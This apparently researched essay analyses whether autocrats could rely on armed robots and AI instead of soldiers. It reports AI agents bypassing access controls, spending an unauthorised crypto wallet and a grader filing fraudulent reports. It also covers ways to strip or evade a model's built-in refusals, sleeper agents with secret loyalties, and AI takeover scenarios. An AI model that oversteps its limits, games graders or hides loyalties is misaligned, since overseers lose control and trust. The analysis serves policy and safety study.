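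How many operators a ruler would need depends on how much the robots can do by themselves. Sheikh Hasina sent out 27,000 soldiers in Bangladesh in 2024. Suppose a third of them were on duty at any time, and a ruler replaced those 9,000 with robots that stayed on the streets day and night. With one operator for each robot and three shifts a day, the ruler would need 27,000 operators, as many people as before. If each operator could run ten robots at once, 2,700 would be enough, but they would have to leave most of the moving and watching to the robots. Much of the saving therefore depends on autonomy, even if a person still approves every shot.

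A ruler who only wants to kill people needs far fewer operators, because drones do not have to stay in the street. Vectus Global sent nearly 200 people to Haiti on a one-year contract, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. An unknown number of Haitians worked with them, but the total was probably small compared with an army. Drone attacks rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January.

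Israel's army says that the West Bank turrets improve supervision of its soldiers, which supports the point about records. A recording makes shirking much harder to hide. Somebody still has to check the recordings, but software could pick out the operators who fire less often than their colleagues. The recordings would also be excellent evidence at a trial after the ruler's fall, so an operator who expected the ruler to lose would have more reason to refuse. A loyal supervisor could promise to delete them, but operators might not believe the promise.

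The plan to guard the operators is less convincing. An operator with a loaded drone is effectively armed, and could send it against the guards or the palace. The guards could also refuse orders, and the ruler would depend heavily on their commander. In Tunisia, the head of the presidential guard helped end Ben Ali's rule by telling him that he was no longer safe. Putting operators together in a few rooms might also help a refusal spread, because everyone would see the first person put down the controls. The ruler could separate them, as Deng Xiaoping's officials separated the generals in 1989, but would then need more guards.

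The reader's argument is persuasive about individual operators, because one who objected would have little chance of hiding it and could be replaced within minutes. It is weaker against a refusal by a whole shift or by the officer in charge. A ruler would therefore still depend on people who could defect, but there would be hundreds or a few thousand of them instead of tens of thousands, and the ruler could choose and pay them with much more care.

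### What Chinese police bought after unrest

Some of the best evidence on what an autocracy buys when people protest is about surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares unrest in each Chinese prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with the facial-recognition AI that its police and other public security agencies bought in the next quarter. The unrest data come from news reports and cover 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. The purchase data come from almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 that public security agencies gave to facial-recognition firms.

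When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.20 standard deviations higher. Judging by the averages in the article, roughly 18 more incidents went with 0.7 of an extra contract, where a typical prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. The effect is real but modest, since it takes a lot of unrest to produce one more contract.

Unrest and purchases could both rise for some other reason, such as rapid economic growth, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder and rain, affects whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture. The weather has no obvious connection to police budgets, so if purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest is probably the reason. Measured this way, the effect was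 larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

Testing whether the technology reduces unrest was harder, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually encourages unrest, and found that it had a weaker effect where the police already had a lot of facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Facial recognition combined with many high-resolution cameras had a larger effect, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, which suggests that the effect came from police use and not from a generally modern local government.

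Buying facial recognition also changed police hiring. A year later, departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs, where officers meet crowds face to face. Even without armed robots, China's police were therefore already moving towards a smaller workforce with a larger share of its staff at desks.

This is still weak evidence that autocrats would buy autonomous weapons. A facial-recognition system cannot shoot anyone if it fails or falls into the wrong hands, so a ruler can buy one without worrying much about losing command of it. The main results also cover only purchases by local agencies dealing with local unrest, not contracts signed by the central and provincial governments. None of these agencies faced an uprising that threatened to bring down the regime. Beraja and colleagues caution that they do not attribute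 China's political stability mainly to AI.

Surveillance could reduce the demand for armed machines. If the police can identify organisers early and frighten others into staying at home, fewer crowds will grow large enough for a ruler to need the army or machines to replace it. But the same cameras and databases could also help armed machines find their targets, as Roff imagined. The purchases also helped the industry grow. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, firms had produced about 49 percent more software, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. Rulers elsewhere will therefore find it easier to buy the surveillance half of such a system.

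Purchases of armed robots by interior ministries and presidential guards would be better evidence, especially if they rose after soldiers refused orders. An army that buys the same robots may only be preparing for war.

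## Can a machine be built to refuse an unlawful order?

Engineers can train an AI system to refuse some orders, including an order to fire on a peaceful crowd. But whoever controls the system can usually remove the refusal with more training. Built-in refusals would therefore do little to restrain an established autocrat who has capable engineers, though they could do more to restrain an elected leader who is trying to become an autocrat.

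### Refusal as a design choice

Simple autonomous weapons cannot refuse orders. A gun turret might, for example, fire whenever its software is at least 90 percent sure that it has detected a person inside a marked area. The software uses only the detection and the location, so it has no information about who sent the turret there or whether a court would call the order a crime. Designers could add a condition that the turret must not fire at anyone without a visible weapon. It would then spare an unarmed crowd, but a technician could delete the condition in minutes.

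General-purpose AI models, like the ones behind chatbots, can process the order itself. They take instructions in ordinary language, and their training text includes laws, court judgments and histories of massacres. Armed forces already use them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was reportedly used in the US raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting against Iran. A model used this way does part of a staff officer's job, and developers can train it to decline some of those tasks.

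Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives it knowledge but doesn't make it refuse reliably. They then train it on sample requests paired with the replies they want, including some refusals. The model then produces several replies to the same request, and people or other models score them against written rules. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring replies more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to decline harmful requests, even when they are worded differently from those in its training.

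An owner who has the weights can use the same method in reverse, training the model further on examples in which it complies, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building it. Engineers can also look for the internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppress it. A customer who can use the model only through the developer's servers needs the developer's help to do either.

### What should count as a reason to refuse?

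Lawyers first discussed disobedient robots mainly in connection with war. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard propose that a military AI should check every order it receives. It would keep verifying the target and comparing the expected harm to civilians with the military gain. It would also look for signs that a human flaw, such as revenge or self-preservation, lay behind the order, and if it found any, it should reject the order even if it complied with the law of war.

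Armies disagree about when a soldier may disobey. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey only when the ordered act is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires an order to respect human dignity and be useful to the service. Programmers would have to choose between such standards. Grimal and Pollard recognise that refusals could add to the confusion of battle. To address this, they propose dividing the checks among several programs, each making only one determination.

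Grimal and Pollard compare their machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. They admit in a footnote that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's whole 737 Max fleet in 2019. The comparison also assumes that the pilot wants to stay in the air. Their machine would correct commanders' mistakes, but a ruler who orders a massacre usually does so deliberately. A crackdown on a peaceful crowd is also not normally an armed conflict, so the machine would need rules written for policing.

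The proposal for "law-following AI" covers more than war. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is about AI agents, defined as systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. People already use computers to break the law, and agents could break it for them. Under the proposal, an agent would have legal duties without having all the rights of a person, and its designers would put those duties above its user's instructions. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents are built this way before giving them any official power.

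Forethought supports the idea but lists several unsettled questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break one. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for the legal part of the proposal in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. The paper treats technical feasibility as a separate problem.

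In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues propose the narrower rule that AI systems should not help anyone stage a coup. They want developers to write it into the documents that describe how a model should behave and into their contracts with governments. A short rule is easier to explain and test than a whole legal code. But this one might not cover the crackdowns of 1989 and 2011, because a ruler who already holds power is not staging a coup by shooting protesters.

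### What Anthropic tells its model

Anthropic trains its general-access models with *Claude’s Constitution*, a long document describing how they should behave, which it published in January 2026. In it, Askell and Carlsmith share Davidson and colleagues' worry that AI could replace the people whose cooperation an illegitimate seizure of power has needed until now. They want Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". "Just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request.

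Askell and Carlsmith mostly leave the model to judge what is illegitimate. They tell it to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair methods, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Their examples of illegitimate conduct include coups, persecuting dissidents and postponing required elections indefinitely. They reserve an absolute ban for flagrant attempts to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate" degrees of control.

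The document describes a mild form of refusal. Claude may object or decline, preferably before it starts a task, but it should generally avoid drastic action of its own. It should not undermine appropriate human oversight, for example by resisting an instruction to stop. Of the forms of soldier defection, this allows open refusal and rules out anything like a coup. The document's emphasis on honesty probably also rules out shirking, as when the divisional commander Xu Feng pretended in 1989 that his radio had broken.

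The standards would give different answers in two situations that matter here. The table assumes that each machine works as its designers intend.

| Standard | A president orders the machine to help close parliament illegally | An established autocrat legalises the shooting of protesters, then orders it |
|---|---|---|
| The law of war (Grimal and Pollard) | Little guidance, since there is no armed conflict | Little guidance, for the same reason |
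| The law in general (O’Keefe and colleagues) | Refuses | May obey, unless its duties include international law |
| No help with coups (Davidson and colleagues) | Refuses | May obey |
| Judgement about legitimate power (Askell and Carlsmith) | Refuses | Probably refuses |

Anthropic's document describes how the company intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic warns in the preface that Claude may not always behave that way. The document covers only general-access models. Anthropic has other models for specialised uses that do not fully fit it, so the passage about the soldier is weak evidence of how a model built for an army would behave.

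Testing would be better evidence than a statement of intentions, but Forethought considers current methods of measuring an AI system's lawfulness insufficient. A useful test would give a model pairs of orders that differ mainly in whether they are lawful, such as clearing a street of gunmen and clearing it of marchers. It would count both lawful orders refused and unlawful orders obeyed, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the unlawful orders. It would also need to make some of the unlawful orders look lawful, because real orders to shoot a crowd usually come with a claim that the targets are terrorists.

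### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought openly over who should set such limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept a similar term, and the company refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

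The department had acted under two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's action under the other law. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree.

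Even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other companies' models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that soldiers liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster. Michael also said relying on a single model had been a mistake.

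The dispute began over the terms of a contract, so the refusal came from a company's executives, not from a machine. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, which a law-following model would have allowed, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses even if they were legal. The Pentagon found other suppliers and punished Anthropic. The case is good evidence of how a large buyer treats a supplier that sets limits, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a model declines an unlawful order.

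However, the replacement was still incomplete six months after the removal order, even though the Pentagon is rich and had several willing suppliers. Sheikh Hasina fell 17 days after she sent her soldiers out. A ruler who discovered during an uprising that the machines would not fire might not have time to replace them. That risk gives any ruler a reason to keep several models ready, as the Pentagon now does. Davidson and colleagues also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no one company's system can put someone in power. But having several suppliers makes it easier to switch away from a model that refuses.

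### How an autocrat could get round a refusal

A ruler who expects to need force has several ways to avoid depending on a machine that might refuse.

| Method | What the ruler needs | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model that does not refuse | A willing supplier, or engineers to build one | All capable developers training similar refusals |
| Retrain the model | Its weights and a few engineers | Developers keeping the weights on their own servers |
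| Change the law | A compliant legislature, or emergency powers | A standard that does not depend on national law |
| Deceive the model | Control over the information it receives | Independent cameras and records |
| Split the order into harmless-looking tasks | A few people who know the whole plan | Checking related tasks together |
| Leave the model out of the firing decision | A simple targeting program | Physical or software limits on the weapon itself |

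The 1989 crackdown in Beijing shows the weakness of relying on national law. General Xu Qinxian objected to enforcing martial law mainly on political grounds, but a machine that followed Chinese law as the government interpreted it might well have driven into the city.

Askell and Carlsmith try to close this gap. They write that laws may change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. Developers who take this approach make the standard harder for a legislature to rewrite. But the model then has to decide what counts as legitimate, which is less predictable than applying a statute and harder for anyone else to check.

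A ruler may find it easier to deceive the machine than to change the law. Syrian soldiers sent to fight "terrorists" in 2011 could see that the protesters were unarmed. A model that plans an operation from reports and maps may never receive that information. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude often has little context, cannot always verify what people tell it and may be the target of deliberate deception. A model with live video would be harder to fool, but the ruler's staff would usually decide which video it received.

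A ruler can also test in advance whether a machine will refuse. Engineers could give a model the same order a thousand times in a simulation, count the refusals and retrain it until there were none. If the model behaved the same way when the real order came, the ruler would know more about its obedience than any autocrat has known about an army's. Hasina, for example, could not rehearse a massacre with 27,000 soldiers to see who would take part.

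### When the machine is wrong

A machine built to refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. How much this matters depends on how often its commanders break the law. Suppose a machine receives 1,000 orders and refuses, on average, 90 percent of unlawful ones and 2 percent of lawful ones. If 10 of the orders are unlawful, it will refuse about 9 of those and 20 lawful ones. If 500 are unlawful, it will refuse about 450 of those and 10 lawful ones.

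| Orders that are unlawful | Unlawful orders refused | Lawful orders refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | about 20 | about 69% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 10 | about 2% |

In a country whose commanders rarely give unlawful orders, about two-thirds of this machine's refusals would be mistakes. Officers would learn to see refusals as faults and press for an override. During a crackdown, the same machine would almost always be right to refuse. The protection would therefore seem most like a nuisance in stable democracies, the countries most likely to install it.

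Machines would also be more likely than soldiers to make the same mistakes as one another. Copies of one model tend to respond in the same way to the same order and information. Askell and Carlsmith give this duplication of errors as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement. Unlike the soldiers in the ten-unit example, ten units of machines running one model would not wait for each other, so they might all refuse at once. But one round of retraining, or one convincing lie, could make them all obey, whereas a ruler would have to win over a great many people to get the same result from 27,000 soldiers.

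A commander loses control of a machine whenever it refuses an order, whether or not the refusal is right. Even a machine trained to behave well is out of its rightful commander's control while it refuses a lawful order. An autocrat may therefore find a law-abiding machine nearly as alarming as a faulty one, and will have other reasons to worry about machines that disobey when nobody intended them to.

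A democratic army could reduce this drawback by allowing the machine to refuse orders but never to act against its commander. If it mistakenly refused to fire, soldiers could still carry out the order. This works only if the army keeps enough soldiers, which fits Davidson and colleagues' suggestion that a human army should handle any human insurrection.

### Protection before anyone has seized power

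The objections about retraining and choosing another model depend on the ruler already controlling the engineers and the budget. A leader who wants to overturn a democracy starts with the machines it has bought. Before any coup attempt, a legislature could require military robots to obey the law over the head of state. The developers in Davidson and colleagues' scenario left that priority unsettled. The leader would then have to get the robots retrained or replaced before the coup, and the engineers doing the work would have a chance to object or warn someone.

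South Korea is a recent example of how little time a leader may have. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and the attempt collapsed within hours. Forethought says that various commanders refused orders and thinks their refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. If machines trained to refuse had replaced those commanders, Yoon would have had only hours to retrain them.

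South Korea also shows how hard the machine's task would be. Its constitution allows a president to declare martial law in some circumstances, so an AI system would have had to recognise quickly that this declaration was illegitimate while the president, and perhaps the defence minister, insisted it was lawful. Human commanders had the same problem, but they could telephone each other, watch the news and delay.

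Some limits do not require a machine to judge whether an order is lawful. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise certain uses, restricting where a weapon can operate, and capping the amount of autonomous force that one person can command. With a location limit, a robot bought to defend a border would not work in the capital, whatever reasons the president gave. Engineers could remove these limits too, but the leader would have to find willing engineers and keep their work secret. Forethought also proposes detailed logs of how governments use AI, automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies, and better protection for whistleblowers, all of which would make secrecy harder.

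According to Forethought, the only US rule specific to autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. A law would be harder to remove, and Congress has to pass defence legislation every year. Forethought accepts that some of its proposals could slow the adoption of AI and that a democracy also has to keep up with foreign rivals. A government that fears war may therefore want machines with as few limits as possible.

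People who already live under an autocrat would get much less protection from any of this. They would have to rely mainly on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to sell, or could keep the model's weights on their own servers and cut off service when the shooting started. That might restrain the ruler of a poor country with no AI industry, at least until another supplier offered a model without conditions, but not a government that can build its own models.

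## What could make a ruler fear armed machines?

A ruler could lose command of armed machines in five main ways: they malfunction, their AI pursues aims nobody gave it, an enemy hijacks them, an insider with the access codes turns on the ruler, or a foreign supplier cuts them off. Some of these could happen much faster than a mutiny, and a flaw shared by every machine could affect the whole force at once. The recent evidence comes mostly from AI agents and computer networks, not weapons. It shows that such failures happen but is a poor guide to how often an army would suffer them.

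### Who ends up in control, and how fast

Each kind of failure leaves the ruler unable to command the machines, but each has a different remedy. The speeds in the table are rough judgements, and the table leaves out refusals that designers build in.

| Cause | Who gains control | How fast | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Nobody | Seconds or minutes | Testing, and limits on where and for how long a weapon can fire |
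| AI pursuing other aims | Nobody, or the AI itself | Perhaps months unnoticed, then very quickly | Better training and monitoring, though neither is reliable yet |
| Hijacking | A foreign state, rebels or criminals | Months of preparation, then minutes or hours | Secure networks, and different software in different units |
| Capture by an insider | A commander, technician or developer | As long as it takes to send an order | Dividing the codes among several people |
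| Dependence on a foreign supplier | The supplier or its government, usually only to stop the machines | At once if they need the supplier's servers, weeks or months if they need parts | Domestic production, stockpiles and several suppliers |

A ruler could lose command of machines faster than soldiers usually defect. Ceaușescu's army obeyed him for five days after the first shootings in Timișoara, and the mutiny in Niger in August 2026 lasted about a day. Mutineers also have to talk to one another, which gives informers a chance to hear of the plan. Once a mutiny begins, the ruler can bargain with its leaders or send other units against them. A ruler who loses command of machines may have only minutes to respond, and sometimes nobody to bargain with.

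### Errors and the chain of command

A turret that mistook the ruler's own guards for attackers might keep firing until someone switched it off or it ran out of ammunition. But unless it killed key people at a critical moment, most rulers would survive such an error, because no one would be leading an attempt to take power.

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, argues in *Military and killer robots* that autonomy disrupts the chain of command even when the weapon works properly. In an ordinary army, orders pass from a commander down to the person who pulls the trigger. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can use force for some time without further human approval, so its operator does not decide exactly where, when or against whom it fires. The coalition also doubts that an operator who could cancel an attack would be able to follow the data fast enough to use that power well. Human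 chains of command can be inexact too, as with the vague order to open fire in Beijing in 1989.

The coalition is writing for soldiers who want to fight lawfully. An autocrat may not care which protesters a machine shoots, but he would care about being able to stop it. In Leipzig in 1989, officials called off their operation within minutes when far more people marched than they had expected. A ruler who changed his mind that late would need machines he could recall just as quickly.

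An autocrat should worry more about another point from Stop Killer Robots, that when an autonomous weapon does something unexpected, it may be hard to tell whether it has malfunctioned or an enemy has tampered with it. A ruler whose machines stopped working outside the palace would not know whether to call an engineer, shut down the network or arrest the commander. A suspicious ruler might assume treason and arrest the technicians who could have fixed a fault.

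### AI that pursues other aims

AI researchers call it "misalignment" when a model fails to follow instructions, or does things its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its AI agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of them.

In one case, an AI agent was collecting hospital statistics when a government website blocked its request. It got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and spent it on something it needed for its task.

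Nobody took control of these agents, and both were trying to finish their assigned work. They behaved more like officers who exceed their orders than like mutineers. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an agent in one of six earlier cases removed an "obligation to be subservient", which sounds more rebellious. But none of the cases described here involved an AI trying to take power from the people who ran it.

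Three things from these cases probably carry over to weapons. The first is that a capable agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle. A general-purpose AI directing a ruler's robots might find a way around a rule that kept them out of the capital, or around an officer who was slow to give permission. A simple turret that fires at anyone in a marked area could not do this, so this danger grows with the machine's abilities.

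Misbehaviour can also go unnoticed for a long time. The four cases OpenAI added in October had all happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. A robot shooting a minister would be obvious immediately, but an AI system could copy some access codes months before the ruler found out.

Using AI to watch other AI does not fully solve the problem either. An automated grader at OpenAI marked some of the hospital agent's responses as correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, discussing an earlier incident, argued that when graders miss successful cheating, they reward it and make it more likely to recur. On 6 October a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation. Rulers have long had trouble finding someone to watch the people who watch their soldiers, and they would have the same trouble with automated graders.

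Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these 19 cases, because there is no total number of tasks to compare them with. OpenAI also says it has since tightened its security, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. But OpenAI chose to publish its failures, while a company that sells weapons to an autocrat would have strong reasons to hide its own.

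A misaligned AI with more ambitious aims could take control itself. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought suggest that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and that the AI could take power from him if the coup succeeds. They add that people are less likely to try this with obviously misaligned systems, so the danger comes mainly from AI that seems obedient.

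### Hijackers

In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that the operation began in June and that the hackers used a fake job interview and hidden software to get into two engineers' computers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's own AI tools to help them reach the computers of two more engineers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that every other step was conventional and didn't need AI.

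The theft therefore took months to prepare, and the AI tool was only one step in it. But an AI system inside a network may have access that outsiders lack, and an enemy who takes it over can use that access. A ruler's enemies might find it easier to target an AI that plans patrols or schedules repairs for a robot force than to target the robots.

Segal also pointed out that an employee who suspects that a job interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job. He did not claim that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. An officer who let a foreign spy into a dictator's robot network would risk far more than that employee and might not believe such a promise, so the dictator could be among the last to learn of the breach.

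Hijacking weapons is harder than stealing money in some ways. A thief only has to move the money once, but a hijacker has to keep control of a robot while its owner tries to get it back. Armies can also keep weapons off the internet, which an exchange cannot do with its engineers' computers. The closest thing to a hijacked weapon that Stop Killer Robots mentions is a 2012 demonstration in which researchers used a false GPS signal to change an unmanned aircraft's path but did not take over any weapons.

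Protecting machines against hijackers can make them harder to command. An enemy can stop a weapon that needs a constant radio signal by jamming the signal. A weapon that works without one avoids this problem, but the ruler may be unable to call it back. Supporters of autonomous weapons count the ability to operate without secure communications as an advantage, but a ruler who might want to cancel an order would have to give up some of it.

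### Insiders and secret loyalties

A ruler cannot personally direct thousands of machines, so other people have to hold some of the control codes. An officer who defected with the codes for hundreds of robots could start with all those robots, without having to persuade any soldiers. By contrast, Colonel Tarhouni began with 11 men in Tunisia in 2011 and needed other units to join him.

The obvious remedy, which Forethought recommends for democracies, is to require several people to approve an order. This would also protect an autocrat from any one officer, but each person whose approval he needs could refuse to approve firing on a crowd. The remedy therefore restores some of the check on his power that the machines were supposed to remove.

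A ruler could keep all the machines' control codes himself, but then the machines would be useless whenever nobody could reach him. Whoever captured him might also capture his army. Algeria's President Bouteflika was almost fully paralysed for the last six years of his rule, and a ruler in that condition would need somebody else to give the orders.

Secret loyalties are a harder problem, because the insider may not appear to have any codes. Forethought uses the term for AI that appears to serve the institution that owns it but secretly works for someone else, like a human spy. That person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company, but could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary.

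Suppose an AI company's chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey him. He orders them to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models help design their successors and pass the loyalty on. An army then buys robots that run on one of the later models. The army tests them carefully but doesn't find the loyalty, because the models try to pass the tests and the tampering took place long before the army was involved. The executive can then order the robots to seize power whenever he likes.

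No weapon is known to have had hidden goals, but researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them. In April 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that building it into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. It expected this to get easier as AI took over more AI research, because fewer people would see what was being changed.

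Secret loyalties would weaken one of the main attractions of machines for an autocrat, which is that he can test their obedience in advance. A model secretly loyal to someone else would obey him in every simulation and turn on him only when that person told it to. A disloyal general can also pass every test, but he usually has to recruit other officers before he can act, and any of them might report him.

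Forethought's main remedy is an audit in which outside experts examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. But an auditor could also be disloyal, and if one company is far ahead of the others, there may be nobody outside it with the expertise to find what it has hidden. These risks are another reason for an army to buy from several developers.

### Suppliers who can switch the machines off

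A foreign supplier can usually stop the machines but can't direct them unless it has also built in a secret loyalty. It might be able to disable an army of robots by turning off a server. Autocrats who rely on foreign troops have a similar problem, as East Germany's leaders did in 1989 when Moscow kept its soldiers in their barracks.

The supplier could use this leverage before any uprising, by asking for a military base or a mining contract in return for renewing the robots' software licence. A country with its own AI industry can avoid the problem by building its own systems. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China. A poorer autocracy would probably have to rely on one foreign supplier or combine parts from several, and a combined system would be harder to run.

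### Why one flaw can disable a whole fleet

Soldiers defect one unit at a time because each unit has its own officers, grievances and guesses about who will win. Machines that run the same software share its flaws, so whatever makes one fail can make them all fail. Forethought thinks this could happen even with many different kinds of weapon, if one company's AI designs most of them in a hurry and reuses the same software.

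Suppose a ruler has ten units, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing him in a crisis. On average he will lose one unit however he organises them. But his chance of losing most or all of them depends on how many flaws they share.

| Arrangement | At least one unit fails | At least half fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units that fail independently | 65% | 0.2% | 1 in 10 billion |
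| Ten units with the same software | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two kinds of software, five units each | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| Five kinds of software, two units each | 41% | 0.9% | 1 in 100,000 |

If all the machines run the same software, the ruler has a one in ten chance of losing all of them at once and otherwise has no trouble. If they run five kinds of software, some failure is four times as likely, but total failure is extremely unlikely. A ruler who could survive losing a few units but not all of them should prefer five kinds.

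Human units do not fail independently either, since one refusal can set off others. But refusals take time to spread, so a ruler can try to stop them. He could not do that if one message disabled all ten units in the same second. However, if engineers found the flaw quickly, one software update could repair every machine, while a ruler has to win back soldiers unit by unit.

These percentages understate the danger of deliberate attacks. A random fault will probably occur when there is no uprising, but an enemy or insider who has found a shared flaw can wait to exploit it until the ruler most needs his machines.

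### Why dictators might have the most to fear

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Nexus* (2024), argues that AI is especially dangerous to autocrats. In an interview, Harari and Gardels' *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He says dictators who adopt powerful AI bring in a subordinate "far more powerful" than themselves that they have "no chance of controlling".

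Harari also thinks that AI could take over an autocracy more easily than a democracy. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a highly centralised state, it would only need to manipulate one person, who is probably paranoid and so easy to mislead.

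Coups have removed far more autocrats than nonviolent protest has, which largely supports the first part of the argument. But a ruler who worried only about subordinates would have been badly unprepared for the uprisings of 1989 or 2011.

In the second part, Harari is describing AI that advises a ruler and controls what he hears. This applies less well to a gun turret, which cannot flatter him or invent a conspiracy. But a ruler with thousands of armed robots would probably also want AI to tell him where to send them, and that system could mislead him. For instance, it could falsely report that a loyal general was plotting, leading him to remove the one person who might have protected him.

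A human rival could use the same method. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI system that advises a country's officers and use it to tell them all at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so nobody resists. In Tunisia in 2011, a false rumour took days to spread and persuaded only some of the police. Plotters could use a trusted AI adviser to send every officer the same false report in a moment, and each would see colleagues acting on it.

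In the book review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Robinson accepts that dispersed power makes an AI takeover harder. The review also includes the line "You can't send an AI to the gulag", which matters because autocrats control ambitious subordinates partly through fear. A ruler can still switch an AI off, retrain it or have another AI check it, which is harder to do with a general. But these measures help only if he notices the danger while he can still use them.

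Harari used to worry about the opposite problem. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) dismissed the popular fear of disobedient robots and argued that people should instead fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters ...". The two views are easier to reconcile if they are about different machines. The simple weapons that could shoot at a crowd today will mostly obey their owners, while the agents in OpenAI's reports sometimes do not.

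### Do autocrats act on these fears?

A ruler who distrusts AI can protect himself by giving it less power. In a short undated transcript, Harari says the only thing missing for an algorithmic takeover is for "people higher up" to trust the algorithm enough. So it matters whether autocrats worry about AI and whether that changes what they build or buy.

China is the best case because its government has said a lot about the subject. When President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He had made a similar appeal at the White House on 24 September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

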